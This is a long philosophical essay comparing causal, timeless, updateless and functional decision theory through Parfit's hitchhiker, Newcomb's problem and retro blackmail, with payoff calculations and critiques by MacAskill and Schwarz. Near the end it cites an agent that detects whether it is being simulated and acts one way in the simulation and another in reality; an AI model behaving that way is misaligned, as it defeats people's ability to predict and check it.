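A CDT agent that modifies itself wants its successor to keep choosing whatever would have been best from the standpoint of the moment of modification. The successor should therefore treat anything the modification can still affect as open to influence, including predictions that other people later make about it, and treat everything else as fixed.

This successor is called "Son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes how it would handle Newcomb's problem. It takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both boxes if she examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would produce. Any further agents it creates will use the same cutoff, the moment when the first CDT agent wrote the new code.

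A CDT agent would write in the exception because it thinks box B is full with some fixed probability that it can no longer affect. On that view, a successor that takes one box in this case would give up $1,000 each time. A good enough predictor who examined the original will have foreseen the exception and left box B empty, so a successor without it would apparently do better. The CDT agent doesn't see this as a reason to leave the exception out, because it doesn't accept that her prediction depends on what it writes now.

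Soares and Fallenstein use a pair of blackmail cases to show how expensive the exception can be. In the ordinary one, a researcher who has read a wealthy program's code can release a computer virus that will cost the program and himself $150 million each. Once the virus is released, only a $100 million payment from the program will stop the damage. The researcher releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay. A CDT program would pay, because by then losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher blackmails it. If the program can modify itself before he gets its code, it will become one that refuses to pay, and he will leave it alone.

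In the second case, which they call "retro blackmail", the researcher has a copy of the program's *original* code. The program knows this, and it can modify itself after he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. The researcher accounts for this opportunity in his prediction. A program does best if it is the kind that would use the opportunity to become a refuser, because the researcher would predict this from the original code and give up.

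A CDT program doesn't use the opportunity to modify itself. It reasons that the researcher will decide based on what he predicts from his copy of the code, and that modifying itself can't change that copy. If the copy would modify itself to refuse, the researcher won't attack, and the program gains nothing by doing the same. If the copy wouldn't, the researcher will attack, and refusing will lose $150 million where paying would lose $100 million. So modification never helps and may cost an extra $50 million. The researcher follows the same reasoning in the original code, releases the virus and collects the money.

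Soares and Fallenstein add that a program sure of being attacked would pay up to $49 million to *avoid* the modification. More generally, if the program assigns probability *q* to the researcher's copy refusing the modification, it expects the modification to cost *q* × $50 million and will pay any smaller amount to avoid it.

Changing earlier doesn't help in this case. The researcher has the CDT program's original code, which was written before the program could change itself, even in its first moment of operation. Making the program stick to the best policy it can find wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein note that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies would refuse to pay in ordinary blackmail but would still pay in retro blackmail. It selects policies by their causal effects, and its choice has no causal effect on the researcher's old copy.

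### A face and an old record

Whether changing himself helps the hitchhiker depends on how the driver predicts what he will do. If she reads his face when she stops, a CDT traveller who can change himself beforehand survives almost as often as anyone could, because by the time she looks he is already someone who will pay.

Now suppose that the driver never looks at the traveller. She has a year-old psychological record of him, detailed enough for her to predict with 99% accuracy what he will do in town, including the effects of any change he might make to himself in the meantime. The traveller knows this and reasons that his choice cannot alter a record she already has. If she expects him to pay, she will take him anyway, and becoming a payer would just cost him $1,000. If she expects him to refuse, she will leave him, and the change would make no difference.

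He therefore stays as he is, as the record shows he would, and has a 1% chance of a lift. By his own reckoning, the change would have cost him $10 (1% of $1,000), and he would pay up to that much to avoid it. His expected value is $10,000, while a traveller whose decision procedure leads him to pay the $1,000 even in this situation expects $989,010.

The example would work differently if the driver relied on an old record that didn't account for later changes. If he assumed that the traveller was the same man he had been a year ago, no change the traveller made now would help, whatever his reasons for making it. The traveller would need to have been someone who pays when the record was made. A CDT agent could have met this condition if it had seen the need and changed itself by then, and the earlier it changes, the fewer old records can hurt it. A traveller who already used a timeless procedure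 would not have needed to change, since he would already have been someone who pays.

Self-modification therefore closes much of the gap between CDT and the timeless procedures. When the driver predicts by reading the traveller's face, the timeless traveller's remaining advantage is that he doesn't have to pay for the change or foresee the problem. A CDT traveller would be right by his own standard to pay $500,000 for the change, which would leave him with an expected $489,010. But if he first thinks about the problem when the driver is already studying his face, he has no time to change at any price. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about precommitment in general. It requires foresight and often money, and they consider improvising it case by case inelegant and impractical.

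A CDT agent refuses to change its decision procedure if the forecast rests on information from before the change, even when changing would take no money or effort. How much this matters depends on how often such forecasts occur. Most drivers would judge a stranger by his face and voice, so these forecasts pose little risk to a human hitchhiker. The risk is greater for a program, because anyone who has kept a copy of its original code can consult it years later.

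### Accepting the inconsistency

Some defenders of CDT remain unpersuaded that anything is wrong with it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosopher Simon Burgess and, in a 2015 conversation, Joyce accept the conflict over time and hold that it can be rational. On this view, Newcomb's problem has two stages. Until the predictor has gathered her information, an agent can influence what she puts in the opaque box and should commit itself to taking only that box. Afterwards it can no longer influence the contents, so if it is still free to choose, it should take both boxes. The advice changes because the agent faces a different choice, with different effects, at each stage.

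Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, draws a comparison with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay someone a fortune for sincerely intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would cause a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives before the afternoon, and the person can keep it without drinking. Burgess holds that both problems show how someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. On this view, the traveller would have an excellent reason to intend to pay but no reason to go to the cash machine.

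Joyce's treatment of Rachel is consistent with this. Rachel wishes she were Irene's type because Irene gets to choose with a million dollars already in her account. In Joyce's view, Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, which doesn't imply that she approves of what Irene does with them. A stranded CDT traveller could likewise envy a man who has just been driven to town and still think he would be foolish to pay for the lift.

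Schwarz makes a related point about commitment. Binding yourself to take one box in effect turns your later self into an automaton that is sure to take it. Everyone should bind themselves when they can, but if Schwarz is right, this doesn't settle what someone who hasn't been bound and still has a choice should do.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. They would reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. If following a theory means abandoning it as soon as possible, they credit it for revealing its own flaws, but they don't think it is a strong candidate for the best theory.

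The second argument is weaker. Parfit's man with the drug was right to make himself irrational, and nobody thinks his previous way of deciding was flawed because it led him to do so. Likewise, a CDT agent can be right to change its decision procedure because the change has good effects, even if the later act is a mistake. The inconsistency counts against CDT only if it has some further drawback.

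One candidate is the $200 the agent spent hiring and dismissing the gunman. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a more general argument of this kind by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The simplest case for taking both boxes relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching one for *sequences* of choices, and he gives cases where CDT appears to violate the second principle. If he is right, a CDT agent can't appeal to the first principle in town and ignore the second. The gunman case alone doesn't establish this, though, because the agent lost the $200 only by failing to foresee the chance to dismiss him. An agent that had foreseen it would have hired someone harder to dismiss, or no one.

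Retro blackmail is harder to dismiss, since the program foresees everything and could change itself without penalty, yet still loses $100 million. A defender can answer, as Joyce does for Rachel, that the program never had the option of being left alone, because the researcher's copy of its code had already determined the outcome. Arbital rejects this answer in Rachel's case. She takes the extra money because she believes it is too late to change her type, but her type is just the result of her reasoning, which she has not yet finished.

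## How a timeless agent pays without changing itself

Arbital's answer to Rachel also applies to the hitchhiker, because his type depends on what he does at the cash machine. Until he decides, a hitchhiker with a timeless decision procedure treats his type as unsettled, along with everything that depends on it, including the driver's forecast.

### The same calculation in the desert and in town

In the desert, the driver asks the traveller whether he will pay once they reach town. To answer honestly, he has to predict what his decision procedure would lead him to do there. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry describes this as running a model of his own future procedure. He therefore does the calculation twice, first as a forecast in the desert and then as an actual decision in town. If he models himself correctly, both give the same result. The driver reads the forecast in his face and uses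 it to decide whether to give him a ride.

Now suppose he follows TDT and has reached town. He considers each output that his procedure could give in this situation and asks what else would have been different:

- If the output were "refuse", he would keep $1,000. But his forecast in the desert would also have been "refuse", so his promise would have been a lie. The driver would almost certainly have noticed and left him to die.
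- If the output is "pay", he loses $1,000. But his forecast was also "pay", so he was telling the truth and the driver almost certainly believed him.

He prefers the second, so he pays. He can follow this reasoning in the desert too, so he can say there that he will pay and mean it. He pays by the same procedure he had when the driver stopped, without having acquired a new goal or bound himself in any way.

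A traveller who is never self-denying never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit held that such a traveller can't sincerely promise to pay, because he knows that paying will be worse for him. The TDT traveller is never self-denying either, but he believes that paying is better for him because he compares it with dying in the desert.

Being confident that he will pay doesn't give the traveller a reason to refuse once he is safe. His confidence rests on his procedure's output, so he can't rely on it while supposing that the output is different. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an agent who is sure that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. To consider taking both, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output, and therefore the predictor having foreseen it.

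### How a forecast depends on a later choice

The payment and the forecast both depend on the output of the same computation, so the payment does not have to send a signal back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between two events subjunctive dependence, and it holds whether or not one event causes the other.

"Functional Decision Theory" illustrates subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. If a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator displays, her note depends on the sum and is also caused by the display, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still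 be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

The driver doesn't need to run the traveller's procedure herself, because she can read the face of a man who has just run it. She may misread him, just as a cosmic ray may make a calculator display the wrong digit. Such errors weaken the dependence of her prediction on his procedure without removing it.

FDT faces a logical difficulty, however, because a fixed procedure can give only one output on a given input. If the traveller's procedure outputs "pay" in town, then supposing that it outputs "refuse" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Philosophers call such an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they point out that mathematicians reason about what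 would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky adds that the agent doesn't know which output is impossible until it has finished deciding. He thinks CDT agents are worse off, because they imagine worlds they could already know to be impossible. In the hitchhiker case, this would be a world in which a driver who predicts perfectly has given a lift to a man who doesn't pay.

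The timeless traveller asks what follows if his present procedure gives one answer or the other. He never has to imagine replacing that procedure, so his question is separate from the question of self-modification. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of FDT in which the agent instead asks what would happen if he used a different procedure, and they find that it has the same difficulty. The driver forecasts the procedure the traveller actually has, so he would still need to know what she would have forecast if that procedure had behaved like the other one.

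### Choosing a policy before looking

A UDT traveller reaches the same result by choosing a whole policy. The driver can tell whether he is lying, so the only part of the policy that affects the outcome is what he does when he sees that he is in town. Using the probabilities he had before he observed anything, he values the policy of paying there at $989,010 and the policy of refusing at $10,000.

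When the hitchhiker arrives, he carries out the instruction for someone who is in town. He uses his knowledge of where he is only to find the right instruction, not to reconsider the policy or ignore the cases in which the driver would have left him behind. Arbital notes that the calculation gives the same result before and after he sees the town.

In this problem it makes no difference whether he chooses a single act or a whole policy, because the driver cares about only one of his possible choices. Suppose instead that she takes him only if she expects him to pay *both* if they arrive by day and if they arrive by night. She is still right 99% of the time, and the two arrival times are equally likely. His policies are then worth:

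| Policy | Chance of a lift | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by day and by night | 99% | $989,010 |
| Pay at only one of those times | 1% | $9,995 |
| Never pay | 1% | $10,000 |

Suppose the traveller arrives by day and varies only what his procedure outputs by day. If he assumes that he would refuse by night, paying by day lowers his expected value from $10,000 to $9,995, so he refuses. He likewise refuses by night if he assumes that he would refuse by day. He can therefore end up never paying, although paying at both times is worth nearly a hundred times as much. An agent that compares whole policies avoids this outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of FDT that chooses policies, but they mostly write about single acts for simplicity, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

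### The three formulas

In FDT, the agent's observations also serve to identify which output it is choosing. This is easiest to see by writing the theories as operations on a network of variables. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, also uses such networks to show where CDT and EDT fail. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, each agent picks the act *a* that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

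- EDT: E(*V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*V* is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value given the conditions after the bar. ACT is what the agent physically does, and OBS = *x* means it has observed *x*, here "I am in town". *P* is the agent's set of probabilities. *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

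The EDT and CDT formulas give the same comparison that led both travellers to refuse before. Both condition on OBS = *x*, so the lift is given, and in the CDT graph the lift isn't downstream of the physical act anyway.

The FDT traveller chooses what his decision procedure outputs for the input "I am in town". The driver's forecast depends on that output, and the traveller's chance of a lift depends on the forecast. He therefore compares the overall expected value of being someone who pays with that of being someone who refuses.

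| | Pay | Refuse | Choice in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuse |
| CDT | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuse |
| FDT | $989,010 | $10,000 | Pay |

In the FDT formula, the observation appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets, not as a separate condition OBS = *x*. If the traveller had observed something else, he would have set a different variable.

He pays because of this omission. If he set the output to "refuse" and also assumed that he was in town, he would have to conclude that the driver had wrongly taken a refuser. Refusing would then be worth $1,000,000 and paying $999,000, so he would refuse, as a CDT traveller does. When Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, they include the observation as a condition in the formula but leave it out of the calculation that follows. Only the calculation matches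 their definition of FDT.

The formula also takes the graph *G* as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equally good method for non-causal arrows, such as the one from the traveller's procedure to the driver's forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a method perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the arrow is easy to draw because the problem stipulates that the driver can tell whether the traveller will pay.

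### Whether TDT needs the updateless step

Arbital claims that a TDT agent pays "even without the updateless feature", that is, even if it revises its probabilities when it sees the town. This is hard to check against Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, which explains the core of TDT in words and puts off the formal algorithm. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a more explicit notation, in which the agent computes what would follow from setting a variable in its graph to some value, "given Z". Here Z includes the fact that the traveller is in town, and the result depends on whether he uses that fact before or after varying his output.

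If he varies the output first and then assumes that he is in town, he refuses, for the reason just given. Arbital's claim holds only if he reverses the order. He first uses the fact that he is in town to work out what the world is probably like, in particular whether the driver read him correctly. Then he varies the output and lets everything that depends on it change, including whether he got a lift. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves, and that claim also seems to require this order.

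Suppose he uses this order and was sure before he arrived that he would pay. Since he is in town, the driver must have read him correctly. With a driver who reads him correctly, paying gives $999,000 and refusing gives $0, so he pays.

But suppose he was sure that he would refuse. Since he is in town, the driver must have wrongly predicted that he would pay. If she would predict wrongly whatever he does, paying would have made her leave him behind. Paying therefore gives $0 and refusing gives $1,000,000, so he refuses, as he expected.

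More generally, let *r* be the probability he assigned, before reaching town, to paying once there. The value of paying is then proportional to *r* × 0.99 × $999,000, and the value of refusing is proportional to (1 − *r*) × 0.01 × $1,000,000. He pays if *r* is greater than about 1%. If the driver never errs, any probability above zero is enough.

Arbital's claim therefore holds under this order of calculation, except for a traveller who is almost certain that he would refuse. Such a traveller would have good reason to change himself in the desert, where refusing is still worth only $10,000 on average. A UDT or FDT traveller, by contrast, never uses his arrival as evidence about the driver's accuracy, so he pays regardless of what he expected to do. The argument that a timeless agent has no need to change is therefore safest when it relies on UDT or FDT.

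### Why deciding early gains nothing

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to choose differently later. A timeless traveller expects to pay in town anyway, so committing himself in the desert helps only if the driver treats early commitments differently from later decisions. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls a problem time-invariant if the outcome depends on what the agent does and when it acts, but not on when it decided to act that way. The hitchhiker problem is time-invariant if the driver predicts a traveller who decides at the cash machine as accurately as one who resolved in the desert to pay.

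Suppose the traveller can spend $100 in the desert on a device that guarantees payment. A timeless traveller expects $989,010 without it and $988,910 with it, so he loses $100 by buying it. Rewriting his decision procedure would also gain him nothing, so he would lose by doing it if it cost anything. A CDT traveller who buys the device has an expected net gain of $978,910.

The result changes if the driver judges people who have already committed themselves more accurately than others. If she were right about them 99% of the time but about everyone else only 90% of the time, a timeless traveller who left his decision until town would expect 0.9 × $999,000, or $899,100. Committing himself beforehand would raise this to $989,010, so he would pay up to $89,910 for a way to do it.

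A defender of CDT can object that deciding early and deciding late differ even if they lead to the same outcome. The early decision causes the driver to stop and help, while the late one comes after she has helped. Yudkowsky answers with a case in which a defender of EDT needs the same kind of excuse. Researchers give each subject one of two sodas at random. The "chocolate soda" creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" creates one for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

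When it is time to eat, an EDT agent chooses chocolate because that choice is evidence that it drank the lucrative soda. Chocolate therefore looks worth $900,000 and vanilla only $101,000. Before drinking, though, the agent would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence of which soda it will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. Yet a subject who eats vanilla gets the same payment no matter how early he decided to.

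An EDT agent could say that the two decisions differ because they carry different news. Yudkowsky argues that if we reject that excuse because the outcomes are the same, we should also reject the CDT agent's excuse that the decisions have different effects. A causal theorist will probably answer that effects matter in a way that news does not, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky admits at this point in the paper that he has not yet made the case for judging only by outcomes.

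### Which problems count

In some problems, an agent's reward depends on *how* it decides. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. The superintelligence monitors the agent's thoughts, so choosing the right box for any other reason doesn't help. Any agent that chooses by weighing consequences, including a timeless agent, therefore has an excellent reason to rewrite itself.

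Yudkowsky excludes such cases by defining a class of decision-determined problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent chooses and not on how it reaches the choice. Chance may play a part, so a problem still qualifies if the driver is right only 99% of the time. He describes an agent called Gloria, who knows what each choice leads to, including its effects on people who predict her, and makes the choice with the highest expected value. No other agent can systematically do better than Gloria on these problems. He associates CDT with a narrower class, in which the outcome depends only on acts the agent has already performed.

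The hitchhiker problem doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's strict definition, which allows the outcome to depend only on choices the agent definitely faces at some point. A refuser left in the desert never gets to the cash machine, but his fate depends on what he would have done there. So the definition has to include choices the agent *would* make in situations it may never reach. Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser condition that seems to allow this. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Under the wider definition, Gloria has to compare whole policies, as a UDT agent does.

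### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument that the traveller has no need to change himself has six premises:

1. Whether the driver gives the traveller a lift depends on what his decision procedure outputs in town.
2. This dependence is strong enough that the better chance of a lift is worth the price.
3. The traveller knows both of these things, and in the desert he can foresee what he will choose in town.
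4. The right way to judge an act is to vary the output of the procedure together with everything that depends on it, even after he has arrived.
5. The problem is decision-determined, in the wider sense that includes choices he may never face.
6. His goals are the same in town as they were in the desert.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that he pays when he reaches town. He values the output "pay" at $989,010 and the output "refuse" at $10,000, and by premise 6 he still wants the same things when he gets there. By premise 3, he foresees this in the desert, so he can honestly tell the driver that he will pay.

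Premise 5 then implies that he gains nothing by changing himself. Setting aside procedures that choose at random, any procedure he could adopt would lead him either to pay in town or to refuse. Those that lead him to pay are each worth $989,010 to him, whatever the reasoning behind the payment, and those that lead him to refuse are each worth $10,000. Adopting new goals wouldn't help either, since a traveller who came to value keeping promises would get a lift exactly as often as he does now. He already gets the better of the two results, so the gain from any change is at most zero.

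The same reasoning applies to changes he might consider once he is in town. Suppose someone there offers him a pill that will turn him into a CDT agent for an hour, long enough for him to keep the $1,000. The driver forecasts what he will actually do, so if he would take the pill, he counts as a refuser. Taking it is therefore worth $10,000 minus 1% of its price, since a refuser has only a 1% chance of reaching town and buying it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an FDT agent that has just received a blackmail letter. The agent does not want to switch to CDT for long enough to pay, because agents that would do so attract more blackmail.

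The first three premises are about the driver and what the traveller knows, and they could be false of a real driver or traveller. Premise 4 is philosophical. A CDT agent can accept all the others and still refuse to pay, because in town it treats the lift as settled. Philosophers who reject FDT altogether, as Schwarz does in *On Functional Decision Theory*, have no reason to accept premise 4.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 4 by returning to the calculators. They think changing the traveller's act while holding the driver's forecast fixed is like asking what would follow if a working calculator displayed 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum stayed the same. Yudkowsky also argues that only timeless agents can test their predictions by trying the other act. If a traveller who often gets stranded decides out of curiosity to refuse to pay next time, the driver will probably notice and leave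 him behind, as the timeless calculation predicts. A CDT agent can reply that this tests the effects of deciding in the desert, before the driver has chosen, not the effects of refusing once the traveller is in town.

If all six premises hold, the traveller has no incentive to change his goals or his decision procedure. He would be indifferent to a free change that still led him to pay and made no other difference to his life. This conclusion doesn't extend to problems where a premise fails, such as the one with the alphabetical boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more broadly that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". Their evidence is that they have not managed to construct a fair problem in which an FDT agent does worse than its rivals. They offer no proof and acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal definition of fairness.

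## What the driver must be able to predict

The argument that a timeless traveller doesn't need to change himself assumes that the driver's decision depends on what he would do in town, strongly enough to make paying her worthwhile. In the standard problem she predicts correctly 99% of the time, which few people could do with a stranger. The argument doesn't require nearly that much accuracy, but it matters how she makes her prediction.

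### How accurate she has to be

Let *p* be the probability that she takes the traveller if he would pay, and *q* the probability that she takes him if he would refuse. Survival is worth *V* to him and the price is *c*. A payer expects *p*(*V* − *c*) and a refuser expects *qV*, so paying is the better policy when

*p*(*V* − *c*) > *qV*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *pc*/*V*.

The left side of the second version is the extra chance of survival he gets by being a payer. The right side is his expected payment as a fraction of what survival is worth to him. At the standard numbers this fraction is tiny. If the driver takes 80% of payers, paying is the better policy as long as she takes fewer than 79.92% of refusers.

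Now suppose she is equally accurate about both types, with accuracy *a*. Then *p* = *a* and *q* = 1 − *a*, and the condition becomes *a* > *V*/(2*V* − *c*). With *V* at $1,000,000 and *c* at $1,000, the threshold is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. She only has to beat a coin toss by about 3 cases in 10,000. The threshold rises with the price:

| Price of the lift | Accuracy above which paying is better |
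|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.03% |
| $100,000 | 52.6% |
| $500,000 | 66.7% |
| $900,000 | 90.9% |
| $990,000 | 99.01% |

As the price approaches the full value of rescue, the accuracy threshold approaches 100%, because a rescued traveller who pays keeps almost none of that value. If the driver is right 99% of the time, paying stops being worthwhile at about $989,900. A timeless traveller would pay her any smaller sum and refuse any larger one.

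### Intentions, beliefs and character

The driver could be reading several different things about the traveller, and some of them would let the traveller cheat. The simplest is his present intention. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, isolates this case. A billionaire pays someone for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not he drinks it. Kavka thought a rational person could not earn the money, because he knows that by the afternoon he will have no reason to drink, and he can't intend to do what he knows he won't do. Gauthier disagreed, arguing that someone who has formed the intention should choose only among acts compatible with it, and so should drink.

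A driver who checks only for a sincere intention to pay is in the same position as the billionaire in Kavka's toxin puzzle. If Kavka is right, a traveller who foresees that he will change his mind in town can't form that intention, so for him, checking the intention works as well as predicting whether he will pay. But a traveller who doesn't foresee the change can promise sincerely, get his lift and keep the money.

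Refusing is the better policy only if this loophole almost always works. Suppose the driver reads intentions with 99% accuracy, and let *k* be the chance that a man who would refuse in town sincerely intends to pay when she asks. She gives such a man a lift with probability 0.99*k* + 0.01(1 − *k*). If *k* is one half, he has a 50% chance of a lift and an expected payoff of $500,000, compared with $989,010 for a payer. Refusing is better only if *k* is above about 99.9%.

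The driver can narrow the loophole by asking the traveller what he *believes* he will do, as Arbital's driver does with his follow-up questions. An honest answer gives her the traveller's own forecast, including any mistakes in it. If he predicts his own act correctly 90% of the time and she reads his belief correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, she will predict his act correctly 89.2% of the time.

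She might instead judge his character, perhaps from mutual friends who say that he keeps his word. That helps her predict most of what he does, but not whether he will make a single exception. A man who kept his word to everyone except her would get his lift and keep his $1,000. Parfit's advice to become trustworthy suits a traveller who meets this kind of driver, provided that he doesn't become trustworthy to everyone except her.

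Finally, the driver might predict the decision by running the traveller's decision procedure on the input "I am in town". The forecast and the act can then differ only if she makes a mistake in running it or if the simulated traveller realises that he is in a simulation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay by a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, considers an agent that can tell whether it is being simulated and, in Newcomb's problem, takes one box in the simulation and both in reality. A traveller with the same ability would pay only in the driver's simulation.

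### Forecasts that depend on the choice

An accurate forecast is not enough to make a timeless agent pay. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same amounts as in the desert. An FDT agent smokes, even though it pays the driver. The driver bases her forecast on how the agent decides, whereas the agent's decision procedure has no effect on whether it has the lesion.

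A blush can depend on the traveller's choice. Parfit's traveller blushes when he tries to lie, and he can lie about the future only if he has some idea of what he will do. If he got that idea by working out what he would decide in town, his blush depends on the output of his decision procedure. If the output had been "pay", he would have been telling the truth and would not have blushed. But some people blush whenever a stranger questions them. A driver who takes such a blush as a sign of lying learns nothing about what they will do, and being willing to pay doesn't improve their chances of a ride.

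The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most ways of predicting people don't depend on their choices in the way a simulation does. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might know how the agent has behaved before, or she might paint the transparent box in his favourite colour, expecting him to find it hard to leave behind. She isn't running his algorithm, or anything like it, in any of these cases. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these forecasts as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. A predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most of the cases meant to motivate it.

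Suppose half the people stranded in the desert are Scottish and half are English, and that 90% of the Scots would pay but only 10% of the English would. The driver takes every Scot and nobody else, so she takes 90% of payers and 10% of refusers. Putting these rates into the inequality would wrongly imply that paying is worthwhile at any price up to about $889,000, because no traveller can improve his chances by being a payer. A Scot gets a lift either way, so paying just costs him $1,000, and an English traveller stays in the desert either way. The inequality applies only if *p* and *q* are the chances that *the same traveller* would have as a payer and as a refuser, and here those two chances are equal for each traveller.

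A timeless traveller would refuse to pay this driver. He would also have no reason to turn himself into a payer, because she wouldn't respond to the change.

MacAskill considers a reply he credits to the researcher Abram Demski, that FDT should accept taking both boxes in such cases. He thinks this would make the theory much less appealing, since the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. His objection is weaker in the hitchhiker case, because the reason to pay was that a traveller who would refuse loses his chance of a lift as a result, which is not true of a Scot.

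The cases in between are harder. MacAskill imagines a physical process that tends both to make people take one box and to fill that box with money. With no predictor, an agent following FDT takes both boxes. He then adds someone who looks at the process, infers what the person will choose and fills the box accordingly. He expects defenders of FDT to switch to taking one box, and he finds the switch arbitrary. The person filling the box might only half understand what she is doing, and it is hard to believe that a tiny increase in her understanding could change what someone else ought to choose.

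Suppose people with steady nerves tend to keep their promises and also have a steady pulse. An unmanned truck in the desert opens its door to anyone whose pulse is steady. Now replace the truck with a driver who feels the traveller's pulse and infers that he will probably pay. A defender of functional decision theory (FDT) can say that the driver's understanding makes no difference. On this view, whether the traveller should pay depends on whether his pulse would have been different if his decision procedure had given a different output. If not, he should refuse to pay in both cases.

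However, this reply requires some way of telling when the pulse would have been different. MacAskill points out that FDT has no account of this, and calls the theory a "promissory note" rather than a new theory. The gap matters even in ordinary cases. Suppose the driver trusts the traveller because he repaid his last five loans. If his procedure recommended refusing to pay in town, would it also have recommended defaulting on the loans? If so, his record depends on the choice he now faces, and he should pay. If not, the record would look the same whatever he chose, and he should keep the money. Schwarz asks more generally whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different output in one problem may hold fixed FDT's outputs in other problems. He thinks there are no good models for answering this.

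Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would happen if an agent chose differently. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can see that a box is empty. We would naturally say that if it took only that box, it would get an empty box, since its choice can't affect the contents. Schwarz allows that when a predictor is very reliable, we can also reason backwards from the act and say that the box would have been full. This sounds less natural as the predictor becomes less reliable. If a driver is right only 60% of the time, it would be odd for a traveller in town to say, "If I refused, I would still be in the desert." Yet the expected payoff from meeting this driver is $599,400 for a traveller who would pay, compared with $400,000 for one who would refuse.

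Before either critique appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares had already allowed for predictors whose models contain errors. They also mention a mental picture of the agent and notes on scratch paper as alternatives to a computer simulation. This covers a driver who imagines herself in the traveller's place and gets some details wrong, but not one who judges him by his nationality, because she has no model of his reasoning, even an inaccurate one.

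### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill illustrates a deeper worry with two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If the foreign convention is the opposite of ours, both calculators do the same sum and differ only in notation. He thinks there is no further fact about which description is correct. If so, there may also be no fact about whether a driver is running the traveller's procedure, and FDT's recommendation would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

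*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes setting that question aside. Its agent starts with whatever CDT recommends and departs from it only if it finds a mapping between its decisions and some process in the world that it can use to do better. The two calculators pose no difficulty, because anyone can translate between them by switching the sign. The agent weights each mapping by the probability that it holds. It can check a predictor's claims with randomised trials, which help show whether she is tracking people's decisions or only a trait that usually goes with them.

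This weighting makes borderline drivers matter less in practice. Suppose the traveller assigns probability *w* to the driver's forecast following his decision exactly, and assumes that otherwise she has a 50% chance of taking him whatever he would do. At a price of $1,000, paying is the better policy if *w* is above about 0.05%, so he can strongly doubt that her forecast depends on his choice and still have reason to be a payer. If she asks for $500,000, *w* must be above one third.

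*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* still concludes that its agent should usually take both boxes when the predictor is a shrewd human relying on gut feeling, because the agent can't easily convey its preferred plan to her, which is to take one box only if she is sharp enough to see that it will. But the agent doesn't need to convey a conditional plan. If her gut feeling follows its decision even slightly, simply taking one box has the higher expected value at the usual stakes.

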